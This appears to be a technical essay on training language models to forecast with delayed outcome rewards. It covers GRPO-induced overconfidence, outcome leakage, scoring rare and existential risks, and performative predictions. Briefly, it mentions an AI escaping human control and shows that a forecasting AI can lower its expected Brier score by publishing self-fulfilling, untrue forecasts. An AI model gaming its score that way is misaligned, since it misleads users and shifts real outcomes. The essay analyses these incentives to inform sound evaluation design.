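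Several of the groups that train models on late-arriving outcomes have something to sell. Lightning Rod Labs produced most of *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) and all of the later *Future-as-Label* (Turtel and colleagues). The company calls the later method its "core proprietary methodology" and promotes its own forecasting model. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, the forecasting company Mantic describes training a model on Tinker, Thinking Machines' training service. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes from researchers at Georgia Tech and Amazon.

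| Experiment | Training questions | Horizon | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 10,000 from Polymarket and 100,000 generated | Varied | 0.215 | 0.190 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | 5,120 | Days to several weeks | 0.247 | 0.179 |
| Thinking Machines | About 10,000 | Not given | 38.6 points | 45.8 points |
| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 | 7 to 90 days | Not given | 0.254 |
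| Ye and colleagues | 1,028, at several dates each | Days to weeks | 0.731 | 0.626 |

The figures without units are Brier scores, but they aren't comparable across rows because the questions differ. Ye and colleagues also sum the squared errors over every possible answer, so their scores can reach 2. Thinking Machines uses a rescaled log score, where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100.

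In the 2025 experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model read news headlines from before a random date in each market's life. On 1,265 later questions, the trained model scored 0.190 (lower is better), slightly better than OpenAI's o1, which scored 0.202 and is probably many times larger. The market price did far better, at 0.151. The 0.190 in the table comes from combining seven forecasts per question, while a single forecast from a model trained on only the 10,000 Polymarket questions scored 0.199, so we can't tell how much the 100,000 generated questions helped.

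The model's forecasts still seem to have included information missing from the market price. In a simulation, one-share bets against the Polymarket price returned about 12%, mostly on questions priced between 40% and 60%. The simulation assumed that the model could always buy within a cent of the last price.

*Future-as-Label* reports the largest improvement, but from a low starting point. Before training, its 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.247 on 293 Metaculus questions, barely better than always answering 50%. That is probably worse than always giving the usual Metaculus base rate, which would score about 0.21. Some of the gain could come from the model becoming less overconfident, as its calibration error fell from 0.218 to 0.104. But its final score of 0.179 is also better than the base-rate score, which suggests that it got better at distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.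 Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model improved its score only to 0.239.

Mantic's training raised the score of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, from 38.6 to 45.8 points. That is roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome a typical probability of 65% and giving it 69%, and it put the model marginally ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. The trained model also made different mistakes from the leading models, so it was useful in combination with them. Two of the forecasts in the best group of five came from the trained model.

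These three experiments collected evidence for each question before training, so the model learned only how to interpret it. When Mantic removed its prepared research and forecasting tools, training added 3 points instead of 7. Levy similarly found that the model stopped improving at a level that depended on how much information was in the prepared summaries.

The choice of training questions can also make the task too easy. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, the paper behind the OpenForecaster model, uses questions generated from news articles. It warns that newspapers report some events late, including scientific breakthroughs. A model may then appear to predict a discovery that other sources had already described.

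### Teaching a model to search

During training, Afifi and colleagues' model could make up to three web searches per question, read pages and retrieve economic data. Filters removed anything from after the forecast date. The model made eight attempts at each question, and the reward for each attempt was 1 minus its Brier score. An attempt that gave no answer received 0.55, less than the 0.75 for a forecast of 50%.

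They report that the trained model scored better than every leading model they tested. It scored 0.254, where lower is better, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256. Such a small difference over 265 questions could easily be luck. Both models did slightly worse than they would have by always answering 50%. The market price, which the models couldn't see, scored 0.189.

The questions were hard because Afifi and colleagues kept only those with a market price between 10% and 90%. Some other improvements from training were more convincing. Calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the model went from answering 79% of the questions to answering almost all of them. It also made 2.25 searches per attempt instead of 3.8, mostly because it stopped repeating searches that had returned nothing.

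AlphaBet, the system built by Ye and colleagues, forecasts each event on several dates, using only the news available by then. The final outcome then determines the reward for each forecast, so 1,028 events produced 3,965 training tasks. A version trained on only one date per event scored 0.668, while the full version scored 0.626.

To find out what the model had learned, they saved the articles it found before and after training and gave both sets to several models that couldn't search. The articles found after training improved every model's Brier score, by 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one. So roughly four fifths of the improvement came from using the evidence better, and much of the rest from finding better evidence. Part of the improvement didn't depend on evidence, since the trained model also scored 0.035 better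 with no articles.

AlphaBet did slightly worse when it could carry notes from one date to the next. Training rewarded each forecast only for its own score, so a note in January got no credit for improving a forecast in February. Training therefore did little to teach the model to write useful notes.

### A live loop with a one-day delay

Almost all of these results come from backtests. *AI forecasting in 2026* noted in May that most claims of AI systems matching the best human forecasters rested on backtest results that nobody had reliably reproduced on live questions. Levy entered one trained model in live Metaculus competitions in March 2026 and won a few hundred dollars, which is weak evidence that the skill carries over to live questions.

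*FutureWorld*, an academic project by Han and colleagues, goes further by training a model on live questions. At 8 p.m. each day, it gives the model 500 questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the high temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F. The model searches the web and makes four forecasts per question, which the system stores. At 8:30 p.m. the next day, the system looks up the outcomes, adds the rewards to the stored attempts and updates the model.

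Han and colleagues ran the loop for eight days with three small models. They saved a copy of each model after every day and tested all the copies on the same 500 questions on the same date, so later copies had no advantage from fresher news. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved over the eight days. But the models could look at prediction markets, so some of them may have learned to look up market prices.

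Even with a one-day horizon, an average of 35.65% of the questions over five days had no retrievable answer on schedule. Some sources published late, and some events didn't take place. Discarding these questions wasted the forecasts on nearly 180 questions a day and may have biased the remaining set. Han and colleagues already wait an extra day when using the system as a benchmark, because more answers are available by then. A training system could also keep checking for late answers, but it would then have to update the current model with older forecasts.

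### Why models drift toward certainty

After subtracting the group's average reward, standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This keeps updates similar in size on easy and hard questions, but it can encourage overconfidence even when the reward is a proper scoring rule.

In the worked example, dividing by the standard deviation does no harm because the forecasts lie evenly on both sides of 0.5, so the rewards are equally spread out after a yes and after a no. But suppose the forecasts are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the true chance is 0.7. The standard deviation of the Brier rewards is then 0.057 after a yes and 0.168 after a no. Dividing by it gives updates after a no only about a third of their proper weight relative to updates after a yes.

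| Forecast | Average advantage | Average after dividing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 0.7 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 0.8 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 0.9 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

Without the division, the model learns to favor 0.7, the right answer. With it, 0.9 gets the strongest encouragement.

Ye and colleagues give a formula for the size of the error. If the true chance is $q$, and the rewards have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ after a yes and $\sigma_0$ after a no, then with large groups standard GRPO pushes forecasts toward approximately

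$$\tilde q = \frac{q/\sigma_1}{q/\sigma_1 + (1-q)/\sigma_0}.$$

With the numbers above, the target is about 0.87 instead of 0.7. As the forecasts rise, the two standard deviations become more unequal and the target moves further up. Subtracting the group's average does not move the target. Bereket and Leskovec show that it only shrinks the average push, by a quarter in a group of four.

In their simulation, which used the log score, standard GRPO drove every forecast to the lowest or highest probability available. The calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. The same problem appeared when they trained a language model to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, where the error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy hardly differed, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Ye and colleagues also found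 that the division worsened their forecasting model's Brier and log scores, with no significant change in accuracy.

Turtel and colleagues had this problem in 2025. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%. That version sometimes switched between English and Chinese or produced gibberish, so they added penalties for unreadable text and missing explanations. With these penalties and the larger training set, 13.1% of forecasts were in those ranges, and gibberish was less common.

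Forecasts can still drift for other reasons after the division is removed. Lee and colleagues warn that training on the same outcomes for too long can push forecasts toward 0% or 100%, because the model fits what happened instead of learning to forecast. Levy adds that a very large group of attempts will nearly always contain one forecast of 0% and another of 100%. One of them gets the top reward whatever happens. A proper scoring rule penalizes such guesses on average, but Levy found them a serious problem in small models.

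The scoring rule can also affect how stable training is. Mantic found that training was steadier with the Brier score than with the log score, possibly because the Brier score limits the penalty for one very bad forecast. *Future-as-Label* used the log score but restricted forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999.

### Outcomes that leak between training questions

An update can teach a model what happened as well as how to forecast. Suppose a model trains on the measles question from the first section and learns that the US reached 2,000 cases in 2025. If it then gets a question dated November 2025 about whether the count will pass 1,900, it may recall the answer from training even though nothing in its documents reveals it.

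In their 2025 experiment, Turtel and colleagues used each question only once, in chronological order, because a model that sees questions again after learning their outcomes "learns the future" and overfits badly. The order must account for both the date a question is asked and the date it resolves. If a model trains on the outcome of a question asked in January and resolved in June, and then trains on a question asked in February, it has four months of information that no forecaster had in February.

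The same leak can inflate a test score. The 2025 experiment prevented this by dating every test forecast after the last training question resolved. Afifi and colleagues required only that the test questions *resolve* later, so with horizons of up to 90 days, a test forecast could be dated before some training outcomes. Mantic's training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, and its test questions come from the second quarter of 2025. The training set could therefore contain outcomes from the test period and the months after it, and the post describes no check for overlap.

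We don't know how much difference this makes. Levy regrets not separating the dates in the thesis, but reports that in later experience it hasn't affected results. The risk is probably greatest when many questions concern the same war or election. A developer can avoid it, and the only drawback is having fewer usable questions.

### Forecasts from an outdated model

In a live loop, other updates may have changed the model by the time the outcome of its forecast arrives. The stored attempt is then *stale*, because the current model might no longer produce it.

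Developers can correct for this by comparing how likely the old and current models are to write the same text. Correcting for a whole attempt can let a few stored forecasts dominate an update, because small differences between the models compound over a long text. An attempt in the experiment by Afifi and colleagues contained about 2,200 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. If the current model is 0.1% more likely than the old one to write each token, it is about nine times as likely to write the whole attempt.

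GRPO usually makes the comparison one token at a time and limits its effect. With a common setting, a token stops contributing to an update once its probability has moved 20% in the intended direction. Bereket and Leskovec found that ten updates on the same stored forecasts gave almost the same calibration as one. This suggests that a delay of a few updates, like the one-day delay in *FutureWorld*, does little harm. After a two-year delay, a developer would probably be using an entirely different model, and the old model's wording would be of little use for training it.

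### From weeks to years

In experiments, training on outcomes has improved forecasts made from one day to about three months ahead. None of these experiments trained on outcomes that took years to arrive, and several obstacles grow as the wait gets longer.

Past questions are less useful for training if the model already knows the outcomes, because training then mostly rewards memory. To train on two-year outcomes in December 2026, a developer therefore needs a model whose knowledge ends by December 2024, and such a model is much less capable than current ones. Lee and colleagues add that a model trained on events from a short period may learn patterns that don't hold at other times. For example, a model trained on economic data from a boom may forecast badly in a recession.

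Waiting for new outcomes makes learning slow. If the model has to learn from one set of forecasts before making the next, a one-day horizon allows 365 rounds of learning a year, a 90-day horizon allows about four, and a two-year horizon allows one every two years. The developer could start a new set of two-year forecasts every day, but each set would be two years old when its outcomes arrived.

To get around the limit on past questions, Lee and colleagues suggest using old events that models remember poorly, such as how two obscure quantities compared. Private records could also help because their outcomes may never have appeared in public training data. Lightning Rod Labs has trained a model to predict clinical events from patients' notes, using later entries in the same records as outcomes. A hospital with old enough records could use this method to train a model to predict outcomes several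 years ahead, though the model would learn about patients rather than geopolitics.

Skills learned on short questions may also carry over to long ones. AlphaBet provides some evidence for this. Training on several dates per event, instead of one, improved its Brier score by 0.017 for forecasts made in the last three days before resolution and by 0.072 for those made more than two weeks ahead. For forecasts through 2028, the evidence from OpenForecaster covers only consistency, since most outcomes aren't known yet.

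A developer could already test whether training on questions that resolve within a few weeks improves forecasts two years ahead. Mantic's base model has a knowledge cutoff before August 2024. A developer could train it on questions asked and resolved between August and October of that year, then compare the trained and untrained models on forecasts dated November 2024 about events up to November 2026. The training set would be small, and the test outcomes would share many causes, so only a large improvement would be convincing.

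## Rare, extreme and irreversible events

Waiting longer produces more outcomes, but possibly none for the events people worry about most. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%. The forecast is ten times too high, yet the error worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.000081 per question and the expected log score by about 0.0067. Almost any test described so far would be too noisy to detect the Brier difference.

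If each event has a 0.1% chance of happening, an evaluator can expect one event in 1,000 questions. With that many questions, the log score will usually favor the correct forecast of 0.1% over a forecast of 1%. The 1% forecast scores better only if four or more events happen, and the chance of that is about 2%. With only 100 questions, there is a 90% chance that no event happens, in which case the lowest forecast scores best, even if it is zero.

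As a rule of thumb, if an event doesn't occur in $n$ independent trials, an evaluator can reject any chance per trial above about $3/n$ at the 5% level. Rejecting a 1% chance therefore takes 300 questions without an event, and rejecting 0.1% takes 3,000. For a catastrophe that could happen once a year, that means 3,000 years, and the risk would hardly stay constant for that long.

### Scoring only the disasters

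Because uneventful days reveal little, people may judge forecasters by disasters alone. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists of manslaughter in a case about the lack of a warning, but Italy's supreme court acquitted them in 2015. After the 2008 financial crisis, the press celebrated economists who had predicted it and paid little attention to how often they had predicted crises that never came.

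Suppose a river floods on one day out of 100, and three forecasters give a probability of flooding every day.

| Forecaster | Brier, flood day only | Brier, all 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 90% | 0.01 | 0.802 |
| Always says 1% | 0.98 | 0.0099 |
| Says 30% on the flood day and two other days, and 0.1% otherwise | 0.49 | 0.0067 |

Over all 100 days, the forecaster with real skill comes first and the one who always predicts a flood comes last by a large margin. On the flood day alone, the one who always predicts a flood ranks above the skilled one. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, because a good forecaster will look bad after a disaster and can avoid that only by making worse forecasts.

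The same reversal appeared in a simulation. One forecaster used all the available information, and an "extremist" added 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast. Over all cases, the extremist's average CRPS (the Brier score added up over every threshold, where lower is better) was 2.05, against 0.46 for the other forecaster. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist scored better, with 0.79 against 0.96.

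Real economic forecasts behaved similarly. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The best model lost its lead when they scored only the most extreme tenth of quarters. On those quarters, all four models also seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which is hard to believe.

Giving disasters extra weight, instead of scoring nothing else, has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the evaluator multiplies the Brier score by $w_1$ if the event happens and by $w_0$ if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is $p$ gets the best expected score by reporting

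$$q = \frac{w_1\,p}{w_1\,p + w_0\,(1-p)}.$$

Weighting floods more heavily than dry days means the scoring rule is no longer proper, because forecasters can expect a better score by reporting a probability they don't believe. If floods count 100 times as much as dry days, someone who believes the chance of a flood is 1% gets the best expected score by reporting about 50%. If only floods count, the weight on dry days, $w_0$, is zero and the best report is 100%.

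Selecting cases by the forecasts doesn't solve the problem either. In *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, Taggart (2021) imagines a weather agency comparing an automated rainfall system with a second system that has access to the first one's forecasts. If the agency scores only hours for which either system predicted at least 20 mm, the second system can raise a forecast to 20 whenever that is likely to score better than the automated system's forecast. If only the automated system's forecasts determine which hours count, its developers can avoid the comparison by keeping them just below 20.

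### Weighting the thresholds instead

A better method puts the weight on the thresholds of CRPS. The threshold-weighted version is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(z)\,\bigl(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{z \ge y\}\bigr)^2\,dz,$$

where $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of an outcome of at most $z$, and $y$ is the actual outcome. The weight $w(z)$ doesn't depend on $y$, so every day counts, including the dry ones.

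Suppose the river floods above 5 meters, and the evaluator sets the weight to 1 above that level and 0 below it. A forecaster who predicts 6 meters with certainty every day gets a penalty of 1 when the river stands at 3 meters, because the forecast was completely wrong at every threshold between 5 and 6. A second forecaster, who gives 6 meters a 1% chance and 3 meters a 99% chance every day, gets a penalty of 0.0001 when the river stands at 3 meters and 0.98 when it reaches 6. If the river reaches 6 meters on one day in 100 and stands at 3 meters on the rest, the first forecaster's average penalty is 0.99 and the second's is 0.0099.

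This score is proper for any fixed, nonnegative weights. Taggart also shows that an evaluator can split ordinary CRPS into parts that are each proper, such as one for levels below 5 meters and one for levels above. The evaluator can then report whether a system with a good average score forecasts floods poorly.

In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the extremist again had the worst threshold-weighted score, 0.575. But the good forecaster's score (0.018) was barely better than that of a forecaster who knew only the long-run distribution (0.019). In their other simulations, weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at detecting the better forecast.

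Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, reply that those simulations leave out the main reason for using weights. A system may forecast floods well but get a poor ordinary score because it forecasts ordinary river levels badly, which doesn't matter to someone planning for floods. That seems a good reason to use a weighted score, but not a reason to expect it to work with less data.

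If no outcome in the test passes the threshold, the forecast that puts less probability above it always scores better, even when that forecast is wrong. Lerch and colleagues saw this with 100 observations as they raised the threshold. A threshold that the river reaches several times during the test avoids the problem, but the test then provides little evidence about forecasts of much larger floods.

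### What no proper score can detect

More data doesn't fully remove this limit. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) covers numbers that describe the far end of a distribution, such as the largest possible outcome or the extreme value index, which describes how slowly the chances of ever larger events shrink. The paper proves that no scoring function can guarantee that reporting the true value of such a number gets a better expected score than reporting any other value.

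Asking for the whole distribution doesn't help. Suppose the true distribution $G$ has a highest possible flood, and a forecaster mixes in a tiny share $\lambda$ of a distribution $F$ that has no upper limit. The forecast now allows floods of any size, however small $\lambda$ is. But under any proper rule with finite expected scores, the mixture worsens the expected score by at most

$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,C,$$

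where $C$ is the expected cost of reporting $G$ when $F$ is true. With $\lambda$ at one in a million, that is about a millionth of $C$. Two forecasters can therefore disagree completely about the worst possible flood and get almost the same expected score.

An evaluator can still score the forecast probability that a river will pass 8 meters, but the theorem means that a good score at 8 meters doesn't guarantee a good forecast at 15. Confidence in the forecast at 15 meters has to come from other evidence, such as the physics of the river. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives the same warning about newer AI forecasting models and adds that rare events can require large samples even when a suitable score exists.

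### A loss for one-in-a-million estimates

Estimates of rare events are easier to check when an evaluator can repeat the process billions of times. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study methods for estimating how often a language model gives a particular rare output on random input. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, and earlier researchers had measured them with about 4.3 billion runs per type of input.

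Squared error works badly at this scale. If the true probability is one in a million, a tenfold overestimate costs 100 times as much as a tenfold underestimate, although the underestimate could be more dangerous. The log score has a different problem, since an estimate of exactly zero can cost infinitely much, and several estimation methods do return zero. Parulekar and Liu propose the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. For a true probability $q$ and an estimate $p$, it is

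$$B(q \mid p) = \int_q^p (t-q)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to equally large overestimates. Above 1.5, it penalizes underestimates more, and below 1.5, it penalizes overestimates more. To average over many events, the evaluator multiplies each loss by $q^{\alpha-2}$, so that a tenfold error adds about the same loss whether the event's probability is one in 100,000 or one in a billion. An optional setting gives the rarest events more weight.

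The following table shows the cost of a tenfold error after this adjustment, with $\varepsilon$ small enough to ignore.

| Setting | Tenfold overestimate | Tenfold underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| α = 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| α = 2 | 1.40 | 6.70 |

The best method depended on the value of α. With α = 1.5, a new sampling method did best on two of the three models tested and tied on the third. With α = 2, an older method did better because it tended to overestimate. An evaluator therefore has to decide, before looking at the results, how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm.

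The loss compares an estimate with the true probability rather than with a single outcome. An AI developer can measure that probability for some failures of a small model by running the model many times, but nobody can repeat next year to measure the true chance of a war.

### When more capable models forecast worse

Researchers can use simulated worlds to study large, sudden changes without waiting for real ones. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, computer players compete in Freeciv, an open-source game about building empires. The benchmark pauses each game and generates a written report on the state of the game world. A language model reads the report and forecasts quantities such as a civilization's treasury, population or territory. The game then continues, revealing the actual values. Evaluators can also edit a saved game and run both the original and edited versions, which is impossible with real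 history.

Merrill and colleagues tested 28 language models on this benchmark and compared the results with the models' scores on an index of general capability. Each model gave five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th, for every quantity. More capable models had better CRPS results at the shortest horizon (a rank correlation of 0.67) but worse ones at the longest (−0.42, with a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02). On yes-or-no questions about the same worlds, they had better Brier scores (0.45).

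To find the cause, they generated 50 artificial epidemics. Infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure cut transmission and cases fell. The models received 60 days of unlabeled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. In a control experiment, the numbers rose in a straight line before a similar drop.

| Data | Correlation between capability and CRPS performance |
|---|---|
| Strategy game, longest horizon | −0.42 |
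| Artificial epidemics | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth with a drop | +0.61 |
| US measles, 1928–1962, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 |
| COVID-19 in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Twelve hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| Modern US influenza | +0.14 (p = 0.50) |

The effect appeared when growth sped up before the drop. More capable models raised their upper estimates to follow the growth, while their lower estimates stayed about the same. A drop alone doesn't produce the effect, since the more capable models did better on the straight-line series even when the drop was permanent.

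The measles data are the best real-world evidence because Merrill and colleagues used all 1,339 combinations of state and season that had enough data, each with 12 weeks of history, rather than selecting seasons in which cases later collapsed. They chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data knowing that growth had ended, so those results can't show how often such failures happen in practice.

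The CRPS and Brier results differ because CRPS sums Brier scores over all possible thresholds, including those far above anything that happened. On the measles data, more capable models had better Brier scores at all nine thresholds tested, which were spread across the range of actual outcomes. But suppose a model gives a 10% chance of a million cases and the actual number is 500. The Brier penalty is 0.01 at each threshold between those numbers, which adds up to a CRPS of about 10,000 cases over nearly a million thresholds. Some of the models' errors were much larger. When forecasting a hyperinflation in Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilize prices, then gave median forecasts about seven million times too high.

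Whether more capable models make "worse forecasts", as the paper's title says, depends on what the user needs. In the measles forecasts made 16 weeks ahead, the actual count was below the models' 90th percentile only 21% of the time on average, when it should have been 90%. More capable models set this upper estimate too low less often. A hospital that wants to know how often cases will exceed a planned limit might reasonably prefer those models, but one that buys supplies in proportion to their upper estimates could waste a lot of money.

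Merrill and colleagues also compared two sizes of Llama 3.1, each with and without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On the artificial epidemics, the larger version did worse than the smaller one. The later training made CRPS at least ten times worse on 41% of these series for the smaller model and 63% for the larger, but on none of the straight-line series. This comparison is stronger evidence of a cause than one between different companies' models, though it covers only one older model family.

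Several results limit the claim. Without the treasury questions, the correlation in the strategy game weakens to −0.26 at the longest horizon, which could be chance (p = 0.18). Dropping the three Mistral models halves the measles correlation. Telling the models that the measles numbers described a communicable disease, without naming it, weakened the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08, and a system that reads the news before forecasting would have much more context. But naming the country and period made no difference to the hyperinflation forecasts, even though the models could nearly always identify the crisis when asked.

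The influenza result fits the explanation, because even the most explosive historical flu epidemics overshot by a factor of only about three. But the support is weak, because the modern data showed no significant effect in either direction and the test on historical flu (+0.22) included only seven models.

An evaluator can guard against this failure by reporting CRPS, or Brier scores at several high thresholds, alongside the usual yes-or-no results. Fast-growing series are worth averaging separately, because the effect disappears in a test made up mostly of elections and sports.

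### Outcomes that leave nobody to score

"Will humanity go extinct by 2100?" has a clear answer, but an evaluator can score the forecast only if the answer is no, because nobody would be left to record a yes. In the formula for weighted outcomes, $w_1$ is therefore zero, so forecasters get the best score by reporting 0%, whatever they believe. This rewards people who dismiss the risk, just as scoring only the floods rewards alarmists.

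Other disasters leave survivors who can score the forecast but can't use what they learn. If an AI system permanently escapes human control, a record of who predicted it won help anyone train a safer system. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes such risks as having slow feedback and few good proxies for the long-run outcome. Evaluators have four partial substitutes for feedback from outcomes.

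#### Near-misses

Near-misses are more common than disasters. Suppose a river reaches 8 meters in one year out of 10, reaches 9 meters in a tenth of those years, and tops a 10-meter wall in a tenth of the years when it reaches 9. The yearly chance of disaster is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. A century of records would include about ten years above 8 meters, enough to check the first probability fairly well, but only about one year above 9.

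Parulekar and Liu's sampling method works similarly, with the advantage that a computer can generate as many cases as needed at each level. Some of its estimates were still far too low because they were based on the wrong distribution for the model's internal activity.

People can also read the same near-miss in opposite ways, as proof that the safeguards work or as proof that disaster is close. Ten near-misses without a disaster are consistent with a final safeguard that never fails and, at the 5% level, with one that fails a quarter of the time. The record leaves the most uncertainty about this final safeguard, whose failure would turn a near-miss into a catastrophe.

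#### Checkable steps

A forecaster can also divide a risk into steps and estimate each one. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) uses panels of language models to make these estimates. The models play experts with different backgrounds, give estimates and reasons, read an anonymous summary of the panel's views, and revise. Nobody can observe the true chance that, for example, a given attacker would succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the approach on related quantities that they could check.

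In one test, panels predicted how often AI agents would succeed on three sets of cybersecurity tasks, given the other agents' results. The estimates of the two leading models tested correlated with the real success rates at 0.91 to 0.98. On one of the three sets, the largest error was for an agent that outperformed every agent the panel had seen. Forecasting extreme risks requires this kind of extrapolation. The panels also agreed with human experts on most quantities in three earlier studies, but differed most on long horizons and open-ended counts, where the human experts were also least certain.

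A forecaster can estimate each step toward a disaster well and still misjudge the probability of the disaster itself. Three independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together 1 time in 1,000. If a failure of the first raises the failure rate of each of the others to 50%, all three will fail together 1 time in 40. A list of steps can also leave out the route that the disaster takes, and scoring the listed steps would not reveal the omission.

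#### Pooled reference classes

An evaluator can test small probabilities by pooling forecasts of thousands of different rare events, such as dam failures, coups and bank collapses. If a system gives each of 3,000 fairly independent events a 0.1% chance, about three should happen. If 12 happen, the system's probabilities are too low. This method gives a usable answer within a year or two, provided that people check that each event recorded as having happened really did.

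The result is an average, which can hide large errors. The system might give coups half their true chance and dam failures ten times theirs, and still look well calibrated overall. Splitting the pool by subject would expose this, but leave fewer events in each part. The pool provides no direct evidence about extinction, because anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived so far, whatever the risk was.

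#### Reciprocal scoring

The fourth substitute doesn't need an outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues divide forecasters with good records into two groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to work hard and report honestly, the best way to predict their median is to work out the right answer.

Other strategies can be stable. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize if they all give the same forecast of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all research the question carefully and say 500 million, all do a quick search and say 100 million, or all say zero. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change. If everyone knows that at least one person will always do the careful research, and expects careful research to lead to the same number, only the careful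 answer remains stable.

The researchers tested the method on ten questions that resolved within a month, on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to Brier scoring, to reciprocal scoring against a panel of superforecasters, or to no accuracy incentive. Both scored groups were more accurate than the group with no incentive, and their median accuracy was almost identical (p = 0.40).

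That result doesn't show that the methods work equally well. The average error was 0.06 standard deviations larger with reciprocal scoring, and the 95% interval ran from roughly −0.07 to 0.19. That interval includes a difference as large as the entire benefit of Brier scoring over no incentive, which was 0.18. Brier scoring did significantly better on a second measure (p = 0.03), but that measure is a poor test of people's uncertainty. It adds up the squared distance from the outcome to each of five percentiles, which rewards people for placing all five at the same central value.

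More seriously, reciprocal scoring rewards agreement. If both groups share a mistaken belief about extinction risk, a forecaster who sees the mistake scores higher by repeating it, like a UMA voter who expects the others to follow Polymarket's note. Someone with private evidence has a similar reason to ignore it. To address this, Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Large teams help with obscure facts, but not with a reasoning error that everyone makes.

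AI systems make this worse, since two copies of the same model would predict each other very well, including each other's mistakes. Using different models may not solve the problem if they learned from much the same text. The choice of group also matters, because superforecasters and subject experts disagreed about long-term risks in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, so a forecaster would need a different answer for each panel.

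*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* argues that the method would be worthwhile even if it improved forecasts only one to five years ahead. Many questions resolve within that period, so an evaluator could check whether the people or systems with the best reciprocal scores also earn the best Brier scores. If they don't, the evaluator has little reason to trust their reciprocal scores on questions about extinction.

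## When the prediction changes the outcome

A *performative prediction* changes the chance of the event it predicts, which breaks an assumption behind the scoring rules described so far. For example, a forecast of a measles outbreak can prompt a vaccination campaign that makes the outbreak less likely. A forecast can also make the predicted event more likely. Gordon Moore called Moore's law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how the law began as an observation about the progress of computer chips and how manufacturers then planned around it.

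A forecast is a *fixed point* if it is still true after people have read it and reacted. Some questions have one fixed point, some have several and some have none.

### A forecast that can start a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI system's forecast $p$ of the chance that a bank will suffer a run. The more alarming the forecast, the more customers withdraw their money, so the chance of a run becomes

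$$f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.$$

The forecast is true only if $p = 0.1 + 0.8p$, which gives 0.5. For any forecast, the expected Brier score is

$$(p - f(p))^2 + f(p)(1 - f(p)) = 0.25 - 0.6(p - 0.5)^2.$$

| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.196 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.196 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Lower scores are better, so the only true forecast gets the worst expected score. The usual proof that the Brier score is proper treats $f(1-f)$ as something the forecaster can't change. Here the forecaster can shrink it by pushing the chance toward 0 or 1, which lowers the expected score by more than the inaccuracy raises it. The log score rules out reports of exactly 0 and 1, but reports of about 0.04 and 0.96 then score best.

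Reporting 0 and reporting 1 also get the same expected Brier score, although reporting 0 leaves the bank with a 10% chance of a run and reporting 1 leaves it with a 90% chance.

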